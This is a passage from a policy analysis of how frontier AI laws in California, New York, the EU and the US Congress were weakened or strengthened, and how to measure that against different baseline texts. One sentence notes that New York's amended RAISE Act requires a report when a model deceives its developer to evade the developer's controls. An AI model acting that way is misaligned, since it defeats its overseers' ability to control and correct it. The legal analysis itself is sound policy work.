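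Companies had weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially (75%). Google DeepMind, for instance, had partly defined one threshold as a doubling of the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. The later version refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates, while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but the next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

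The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all material changes weakened a framework. Counting changes also gives a trivial edit the same weight as the loss of a central promise. The study therefore shows that companies often loosen existing commitments, but not that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. In the eight pairs where the company had published an account, the reader would not have learned this for 252 of 392 material changes (64%). The figure falls to 30% if the company only has to name the general class of commitment affected. Under the stricter test, the failure rate was 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Anyone who estimates the no-law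 baseline from company announcements is therefore likely to set it too high.

A clear weakness of the coding is that Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and the sample includes Anthropic's framework. Zhu reviewed the disputed entries, but no second person coded independently. The models' codes matched closely on the direction of changes and much less on whether a company had announced them, so the finding about weakening is better supported than the one about announcements.

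If voluntary commitments weaken over time, SB 53 adds more than it seemed to when it was signed. In the illustration, suppose the no-law score drops from 20 to 10 while the signed law stays at 45. The law's gain rises from 25 points to 35, and dilution against SB 1047 falls from 58% to 50%, even though the statute is unchanged.

But the signed law's score may not stay at 45, because SB 53 makes companies follow their frameworks without setting standards for what the frameworks contain. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If weaker frameworks take 10 points off both the law and the no-law baseline, the gain is still 25. Only duties whose content the statute fixes, such as incident reporting, add more as voluntary promises weaken.

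The law may also affect what companies promise. The duty to justify changes might discourage them from weakening their commitments, while the prospect of fines for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less. Frameworks published since the law took effect on 1 January 2026 are therefore not reliable evidence of what companies would have done without it. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before that date and 72% in later ones. With only a dozen revisions, that difference is too small to show an effect in either direction.

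## New York's RAISE Act: rewritten after it had passed

The largest changes to New York's frontier AI law came after the legislature had passed it, whereas SB 53 reached Governor Newsom in its final form. Both houses approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it, which it did by March 2026.

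### Chapter amendments

A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate changes with the legislature's leaders and the bill's sponsors, sign the bill as it stands, and have the legislature pass a second bill in the next session to make the changes. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment, because every signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that such changes range from technical corrections to significant dilutions.

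New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) describes how the governor, legislative leaders, their staff and the sponsors privately reshape in December what 213 legislators passed in June, with the sponsors committing both houses to voting for the result. Reinvent Albany, in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), knows of no chapter amendment that anyone has stopped or vetoed, so the private agreement effectively settles the law. City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) explains that the arrangement suits governors because it spares them vetoes that would antagonise the legislature. New York Focus suggests that Hochul's heavy use of it may explain why she has vetoed only about one bill in eight.

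Chapter amendments make it easy to compare the wrong texts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act exactly as the legislature had passed it, so comparing the passed and signed texts shows no dilution. The softening is in a later bill with a different number, and its text became public only when legislators introduced it in January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes Hochul's description of the agreement, in which she called the changes "certain clarifications". She mentioned standard criteria for safety frameworks, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office, but not the lower fines or the loss of the rule against releasing dangerous models.

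### What the legislature passed

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates Assemblymember Alex Bores's version of the bill to 5 March 2025. Senator Andrew Gounardes filed the Senate version on 27 March. MultiState quotes a memo in which Bores said AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents.

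The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes filed it, required all four and added a fifth, that a large developer not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes that a model committed with little human involvement. "Deploying" included the developer's own use of a model for purposes other than training, testing and legal compliance, so the rule would have covered risky internal use as well as public release.

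The sponsors amended the bill twice in June. The filed text had allowed fines of up to 5% of everything a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. The version that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June capped the fines at $10 million and $30 million instead. This raised the maximum fines for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered them for those that had spent more. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

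The next version, the New York State Senate's final print of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped the yearly outside audits and the whole section protecting employees. MultiState reports that Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most or all of what the employee section did. The new print also narrowed the definition of critical harm. Harm inflicted by another person now counted only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. PolicyRisk's record of the bill, *New York S 6953*, shows that the Senate printed this text on 9 June and both houses passed it on 12 June.

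The sponsors had therefore given up two of the four items in Bores's memo before the bill reached the governor. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, wrongly attributes the audit and employee provisions to the original Act and their removal to the 2026 amendments. An analyst who relied on it would blame the governor for concessions the sponsors had already made.

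### The governor's offer and the agreement

Hochul received the bill on 9 December and had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing in that time. That week she proposed replacing the entire text with SB 53 almost word for word, according to two anonymous sources who had read the proposal and spoke to Lapowsky for *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* describes the same proposal.

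The two sides at first seemed deadlocked, with Hochul treating her proposal as a best offer and legislators unable to accept it, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They reached an agreement by 19 December, when she signed the June version. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* carries out the agreement by repealing every section of that version and writing new ones. The Senate passed its identical bill 58 to 1 in January, the Assembly followed in March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

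| Provision | Senate text as filed, March 2025 | Passed bill, June 2025 | Governor's offer, December 2025 | Amending law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger |
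| Incidents that count | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | The same, plus critical harm itself | Mostly events that have hurt someone | Mostly events that have hurt someone |
| Distillation clause (small models trained on a larger model's output) | Yes | Yes, above $5 million | No | No |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
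| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power | The same | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same as the offer |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None |

The largest change from the passed bill is the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the amended Act, a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether to deploy a model, but no rule stops it from releasing a model it has found to be dangerous if the framework allows the release. The amended Act also defines deployment as giving a model to third parties. It replaces the old limit on risky internal use with a requirement that large developers send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

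The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but changed which incidents developers must report. The passed bill required a report if someone stole a model in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The amended Act requires one only if the theft results in death or injury. As an exception, it requires a report even without an injury when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

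Losing the distillation clause probably mattered less. Lapowsky explains that legislators wrote it to reach companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reportedly trained models through distillation. But the passed bill placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models, so a company that had distilled one model for $6 million and spent little else would have had none.

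The change from a spending test to a revenue test probably matters more, although sources disagree about how much. City & State points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenues. MultiState thinks both tests cover the most advanced developers. The effect depends on the company, and a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape most duties.

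Some of the amendments made the law stricter. They lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to just over 50, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that they also removed the difficult tests of causation. Every company that trains a model above the computing threshold must now publish a basic report about it. Hochul said she objected to the June text because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds that the June version prescribed less about governance and mitigation than the final framework does, so her objection was fair for the safety plan, but it doesn't explain why the fines had to be cut by 90%.

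### The verdict depends on the starting text

On the illustrative scale from the discussion of SB 53, having no frontier law scored 20 and SB 53 scored 45. Suppose the Senate's March text scores 75 on the same scale, the passed bill 65 and the amended Act 50. The governor's offer scores 45 because it copied SB 53.

| Starting text | Score | Change to the amended Act | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
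| Senate text as filed | 75 | −25 | 45% |
| Passed bill | 65 | −15 | 33% |
| Governor's offer | 45 | +5 | −20% |

City & State's headline calls the rules watered down but credits lawmakers with some wins, so it covers both the loss against the June bill and the gain against the December offer. The sponsors preferred to compare the Act with California's SB 53. Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists ways the Act improves on SB 53 but none of the provisions they had given up since June. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said that the Act proved SB 53 was not the ceiling. Both claims can be true even if the Act is much weaker than the bill the two men had steered through the legislature six months earlier.

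The passed bill is the better baseline for measuring how much the governor took out, because it is the last text the legislature chose without her. Her offer is the baseline for measuring how far she moved in ten days. Neither text shows how much the legislators could have won, since that depends on what she would have signed.

### A low opening bid

A sponsor who pads a first draft makes the final law look heavily diluted, while a governor who opens with a very weak proposal makes whatever she later accepts look like a victory for the other side. Hochul's offer had the second effect on judgments of the RAISE Act, whether or not she intended it.

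The distance that legislators recovered can be written as a share of the gap between the two positions:

share recovered = (final law − governor's offer) / (passed bill − governor's offer)

With the illustrative scores, the share is 5/20, or 25%. If Hochul had opened with a text worth 35 and ended with the same law, the share would be 15/30, or 50%, and legislators could claim to have won half of the argument instead of a quarter. The legislature could distort the figure too. A June bill worth 85 would have reduced the share to 5/40, or 12.5%, with the same final law.

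Hochul seems to have expected to give ground. Lapowsky's sources said that her proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the city's tech industry lobbying group, had been asking, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. One source summed up the proposal as "take it or leave it", but within days of making it she accepted a shorter reporting deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new regulator.

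She may also have meant the offer seriously. Another Democratic governor had already signed SB 53, and AI companies had been asking New York to match it so that they would face one set of rules. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused. One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had frightened her by attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. The published record cannot show what she would have settled for on 9 December, so nobody can say how much of their gain legislators won by bargaining and how much she had been prepared to concede from the start.

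Her veto threat was weaker than it sounded, because her offer was little more than SB 53, which developers would have had to obey even if she had vetoed the bill. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that offer and vetoing the bill. In the political scientists' terms, she had offered the legislators roughly their reversion point, so they lost almost nothing by refusing it.

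### What the Act adds to SB 53

When the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, the no-law baseline consisted of voluntary commitments. Gounardes (2025) pointed out in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. On the illustrative scale, this raised New York's no-law score from 20 to 45, so the gain from the passed bill fell from 45 points to 20, although its text had not changed.

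Lapowsky explains that the overlap is so large because SB 53 regulates how companies run their safety work, and a company that publishes a framework for California has published it for everyone. A state privacy law, by contrast, gives rights to that state's residents, so a copy in another state protects new people. Measured from a baseline that includes SB 53, the amended Act gains 5 points instead of 30, and dilution against the passed bill rises from 33% to 75%, because the amendments cut most of what the bill required beyond California's law.

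The additions that remain are these:

- **Faster reporting.** Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the clock starts when they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The gain is limited because most incidents count only after someone is hurt.
- **Larger fines for repeat violations.** The limit is $3 million, against $1 million in California.
- **A regulator that can write rules.** The new office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Cooley adds that the Department of Financial Services already has experience with reports of cyber incidents and is an active regulator.
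- **Registration and fees.** Large developers must file a statement that names their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay for the office's work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, plus the fees owed. A full year of that is $365,000, a trivial sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.
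- **A second enforcer.** New York's attorney general can sue over a broken framework even if California's does not.

City & State also counts small wording changes as wins, such as requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, but according to Morrison Foerster, the two laws require identical frameworks. The Act is weaker than SB 53 in that it has no whistleblower protections.

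The rulemaking power is the hardest to score because its value depends on rules the office has not yet written. Someone who expects an active regulator could reasonably score the Act well above 50, while someone who expects a passive one would score it barely above SB 53.

The overlap is also less certain for companies outside California. SB 53 is not expressly limited to models used in the state, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply beyond California's borders, but Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply elsewhere. The RAISE Act explicitly covers models developed, deployed or operated in New York. If SB 53 does not apply to a developer based outside California, the RAISE Act adds far more for that company than the 5 points in the example.

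### If California's law falls

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from then on it also insures against the loss of SB 53. If California repealed SB 53 or a court struck it down, the no-law score would drop back to 20 and New York's gain would rise from 5 points to 30. If there is a 20% chance that SB 53 falls while the RAISE Act stands, and an 80% chance that both stand, the expected gain is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 points, twice the gain with SB 53 in place.

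New York's law might well survive a legal challenge that California's would not. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that it is more likely to withstand a claim under the Dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade, because it covers only models with a connection to New York. But a federal law that displaced state rules on frontier AI would probably override both laws, and the RAISE Act would then add nothing, however strong its text.

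Gounardes has already tried to strengthen the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which he introduced in May, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. The verifier would publish a summary. This would restore a form of the audit that the sponsors dropped in June 2025. California's law has no equivalent, so almost all of the requirement's value would be new.

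## The EU AI Act: several opening texts and no single first draft

In California and New York, a legislator files each bill, so each has a single first draft, even when that draft is a placeholder. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has three official opening texts, which three institutions adopted between April 2021 and June 2023. The texts differ sharply on general-purpose AI models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The final rules for these models are almost entirely a gain compared with the earliest text, but a mixture of losses and gains compared with the latest.

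### Three institutions, three opening positions

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then amend the proposal and must both adopt the same text. As Arda explains in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the two have equal standing and up to three readings to agree. If two readings fail, a conciliation committee tries to write a joint text. At any stage, representatives of all three institutions can also meet informally in "trilogues", where they settled the AI Act.

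Each institution therefore writes its opening text knowing that it will have to bargain. The Commission needs a proposal that the other two might accept. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts its position on artificial intelligence legislation* describes the Council's text as its position for the coming negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the June 2023 vote, the Parliament sent the amended file back to committee for negotiations. A Parliament that wants strict rules has a reason to propose stricter ones than it expects to get, and governments that want light rules have a reason to propose lighter ones than they would accept. The published texts don't show how far either did so.

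The positions also came out of earlier bargaining. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists the drafts that preceded it. During their turns in the Council's rotating presidency, Slovenia wrote a partial compromise, France wrote the first complete one, and Czechia wrote four more. In the Parliament, the two lead members published a draft report in April 2022, more than a year before the vote.

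Some softening came before the Commission's proposal too. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) recall in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a leaked version of the Commission's earlier white paper contained a moratorium on facial recognition. The published version left it out, so the public knows about the moratorium only because of the leak. Members of the Commission's expert group also described industry pressure that led the group to drop the term "red lines" from its recommendations.

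### General-purpose models from 2021 to 2024

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had almost nothing on general-purpose models because it attached duties to uses. Most of its rules applied to high-risk systems. These were AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as lifts and medical devices, and AI for use in eight listed areas, including policing, education and employment. A company that sold a general model for no particular use would have had few duties. The proposal mentioned other companies' models mainly in its documentation rules, which required the provider of a high-risk system to describe how it had used any pre-trained models to build the system.

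Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss a loophole in the Commission's proposal. It banned the sale of certain manipulative systems, but a seller could try to avoid the ban by offering a general-purpose system for the buyer to reconfigure. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, later opposed the Council's plans, objecting that the Commission's drafting "did not include GPAI" (general-purpose AI).

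By May 2022, governments were discussing a French text on general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The position that ministers adopted that December extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, but only after the Commission adopted a further legal act adapting those requirements. The Commission had to do this within 18 months of the AI Act's entry into force. The Council of the EU chose this route so that member states would "keep the final say". Providers would check their own compliance. They could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

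OpenAI released ChatGPT days after the Council finished this text. On 14 June 2023, the Parliament approved its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. They created duties for every provider of a "foundation model", which the Parliament defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. In the Parliament's official list of amendments, the column for the Commission's wording is blank beside the new article because the Commission's proposal had no corresponding article.

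France, Germany and Italy resisted these rules in November 2023, during the trilogues. They circulated a paper that favoured regulating uses of AI and leaving foundation models to codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. The member states' ambassadors had unanimously sent the Council's text to ministers a year earlier, but by late 2023 it was no longer a good guide to what the Council's largest members would accept. The three countries had nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law. Their resistance suggests that the Parliament's text was not attainable as written, though it may also have been a bargaining position.

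Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the duties on model providers apply from 2 August 2025. All providers have duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

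### The Parliament's rules and the final ones

*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the final duties. The table sets them beside the Parliament's article on foundation models.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Change from the Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Models with systemic risk | Softer for most models |
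| Testing | All, with independent experts as a suggested method | Models with systemic risk, including adversarial testing | Narrower but more specific |
| Predictability, interpretability and corrigibility | "Appropriate levels" for all | No such duty | Softer |
| Cybersecurity | All | Models with systemic risk | Narrower |
| Reports of serious incidents | None in this article | Models with systemic risk | Stricter |
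| Suitability and bias of training data | Examine and mitigate | Documentation only | Softer |
| Energy use | Reduce it, once standards exist | Documentation only | Softer |
| Quality management system | All | None | Softer |
| Technical documentation | All, including open-source models | Open-source models exempt unless they have systemic risk | Softer for open-source models |
| Copyright | Generative AI: summary of protected training data | All: summary of training content, and a copyright policy | Stricter |
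| Safeguards against illegal output | Generative AI | No separate duty | Softer |

More rows are softer than stricter, but several of the losses come from the single decision to reserve the safety duties for models with systemic risk. For the developers of those models, the final rules are in some ways more demanding. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the final wording, which requires evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The duty to report serious incidents is also new. A company whose model falls below the threshold is exempt from most of the duties that the Parliament wanted to give it.

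The loss of the corrigibility requirement also affects frontier developers. Corrigibility, a central concern in AI safety, is the degree to which people can correct or stop a system. The Parliament's text required developers to design for "appropriate levels" of it, but that phrase was vague and there was no agreed way to measure corrigibility. The requirement's effect might therefore have depended on how strictly the regulator interpreted it.

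The range of risks also changed. The Parliament named the environment, democracy and the rule of law alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. The final definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but only if they are specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale. "Society as a whole" could include damage to democracy, so less was lost than the shorter list suggests.

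Codes of practice may be the nearest thing to a concession to the three governments. Under the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until EU standards exist. But a provider of a model with systemic risk who follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, so the duty is binding. The first code did not exist when the Act passed, so anyone scoring the Act in 2024 had to guess how demanding the code would be.

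Arda thinks the final text is too weak on two of these points because of its exemptions for open-source models and its excessively high threshold for systemic risk. His baseline is an ideal, so his judgment would stand even if the Parliament had asked for less.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems after enactment, so a comparison that covers the whole Act has to include the date of the version it treats as final.

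### Scores that depend on whose models matter

Suppose, for illustration, that having no rules on general-purpose models scores 10, the Commission's proposal also scores 10, the Council's text scores 30 and the Parliament's scores 60. Suppose the final Act scores 65 for models with systemic risk and 30 for all others. Weighting the two groups equally gives the Act a score of 47.5.

| Opening text | Score | Dilution |
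|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | 10 | Undefined; a gain of 37.5 points |
| Council, December 2022 | 30 | −87.5% |
| Parliament, June 2023 | 60 | 25% |

Dilution against the Parliament's text depends heavily on the weights. A reader who cares only about smaller models, perhaps because of bias in everyday uses, would score the Act at 30 and find 60% dilution. If models with systemic risk get 90% of the weight, the Act scores 61.5 and dilution is minus 3%. The two texts score the same when those models get about 86% of the weight. Someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk could therefore regard the final rules as no weaker than the Parliament's, if 65 is a fair score for the Act's rules on models with systemic risk. The missing duty on corrigibility is a reason to think that score is too high.

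### Which text counts as the first draft

The Commission's proposal came first and is the obvious baseline for most of the Act. It is a poor baseline for general-purpose models, because it doesn't address them and so every later text looks like a strengthening. The proposal came out 19 months before ChatGPT, and the Commission may not have expected such models to matter so much, so the omission doesn't show that it opened with a modest bid.

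The Council's position was the first official text with rules on the subject, but 27 governments had already bargained over it. The Parliament's text came more than two years into the process, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) accurately described it as a third proposed version. Supporters of strict rules will be tempted to treat it as the original from which negotiators retreated, because it is the most ambitious of the three.

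It is better to name the institution and date, and to choose the text that fits the question. The Parliament's June 2023 text is the baseline for measuring what its negotiators gave up, the Council's for how far the governments moved, and the Commission's for what the Parliament and Council added to its plan. An average of the three would be a baseline that nobody proposed. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set the three texts side by side during the trilogues and added a "potential compromise" that software had generated from them. This was useful to readers, but combining three texts doesn't show which governments would vote for the result.

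Even "the Parliament's position" can refer to two texts, the June 2023 amendments or the formal first-reading position that Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, three months after the deal. According to a footnote, the later text replaces the amendments (European Parliament, 2024). Because the later text is the negotiated compromise, an analyst who compared it with the final law would find almost no dilution. Using it as the baseline would be the same mistake as comparing New York's passed and signed bills.

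### Counting edited words

Counting edits would avoid arguments over scores, and researchers have tested this on EU laws. The usual measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. If a drafter moves 100 words to another article, this counts as 100 deletions and 100 insertions, even though the law may mean the same as before.

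*Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* introduced DocuToads, a program that corrects for this. To compare the old text "providers shall test models" with the new text "providers shall not test models", it first builds a grid with the old words across the top and the new words down the side. A cell gets a zero if its two words differ. If they match, it gets one more than the value of the cell diagonally above and to the left.

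| | providers | shall | test | models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **providers** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **shall** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **not** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **test** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **models** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Unchanged passages appear as diagonals of rising numbers. An added word leaves a row of zeros, as "not" does here, a deleted word leaves a column of zeros, and a substitution leaves both. A moved passage appears as a diagonal shifted sideways.

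The program then works backwards from the end of both texts to find the path through the grid with the lowest total penalty. Leaving a word alone has a penalty of 0, a substitution or move has a penalty of 1, and an addition or deletion has a penalty of 2. A penalty of 3 discourages steps that would break up a longer match. The program considers only moved passages of about five words or more, so that common words such as "the" don't register as moves. In the example it finds one addition. The edits it finds may differ from what the drafters actually did.

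The paper tested the program on 20 EU laws that had gone to conciliation. Two political scientists, Franchino and Mariotto, had already compared the Council's version, the Parliament's version and the joint text of each law by hand, and had found 525 substantive amendments. The three pairs of texts per law gave 60 comparisons. The program's counts and the hand-coded totals had an R-squared of 0.84, which means that a straight-line relationship with one accounts for 84% of the variation in the other. The R-squared for Levenshtein distance was 0.73. Across 2,328 individual articles, it was 0.76 for the program and 0.70 for Levenshtein distance.

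Moved text explains much of the difference between the two methods. Between the Council's and Parliament's versions of a 1998 law on the Socrates education programme, the Levenshtein method counted 1,768 edits and DocuToads counted 396.

The paper also examined the 100 articles on which the program and the human coders disagreed most. In 39 of them, both found the same change but assigned it to neighbouring articles. In 31, the humans counted a small change in wording as an amendment. In 15, the program found substantive changes that the humans missed. Hand coding is therefore an imperfect standard, and the program was right in some of the disagreements.

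A second test, on 66 German bills, showed that "how much changed" has more than one meaning. Earlier researchers had counted how many articles of each bill the German parliament amended. DocuToads matched their counts well (R-squared of 0.87) when it counted only articles with more than 25 edits, a cut-off chosen to give the best fit. The total number of edited words matched poorly (0.26), because a single amended article might contain three edited words or several thousand.

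These tests support using the program to find amendments and measure their size. But the hand-coded totals, like any count of changed words, don't show whether a law became weaker. Spatial measures of lobbying success, which place each outcome on a policy scale, do show direction, but someone has to build the scale. The paper warns that negations and altered numbers can change a law's meaning with very few edits. In the example above, one edit turns a duty to test into a ban on testing. Changing the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would also take one edit, and would remove the presumption of systemic risk from every model between the two thresholds.

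The general-purpose rules are particularly hard to measure by counting edits. Replacing the Parliament's "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" takes two edits each time the phrase occurs and changes the meaning little, while adding "with systemic risk" after "models" takes three edits and frees most developers from the safety duties. The paper also advises using such methods on texts that drafters revised rather than wrote afresh. Negotiators rewrote most of the Parliament's article, although a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces keeps its phrase about a "standalone model or embedded in an AI system or a product". If the Commission's text were the baseline, the program would count the new rules only as added words, however strict or weak they were.

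A count of edits also cannot show whether the drafters deliberately asked for more than they expected to get. The count would be larger if the Parliament had padded its article with duties it expected to lose, but also if governments had removed duties that the Parliament badly wanted. A low count is just as ambiguous. According to the paper, when one body drafts for another, the number of changes reflects both the second body's power and how well the drafter predicted its preferences.

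## The FRONTIER Act: a baseline that moved within six months

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so there is no final federal text to compare with a baseline, but several texts could already serve as the baseline. Between June and December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, went through a discussion draft, a filed bill and an outline for a rewrite, while Anthropic circulated a rival text. The bill would also displace state laws, so what it adds depends on what California, New York and Illinois already require.

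### Four texts and an election

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison with state laws, *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), shows that most of the draft's duties followed SB 53, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, but that it also required large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. The sponsors called the draft the start of a national conversation.

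The three-year freeze quickly drew opposition from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states, who signed a letter against it on 16 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* describes it as an update of the June draft's commerce provisions after seven weeks of feedback. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte filed it, sorts developers into three tiers:

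- **Frontier developers**, who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- **Very large frontier developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

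The July bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after preliminarily determining that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. This provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the developer can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day.

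On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Democrats then won control of both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act, which would let state laws stand if they protect the public more than the federal law does (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

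| | June discussion draft | H.R. 9925, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | No state law that specifically regulates model development, for three years | No new state duties on developers for disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date | Similar to H.R. 9925, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Stronger state laws stand; weaker ones give way |
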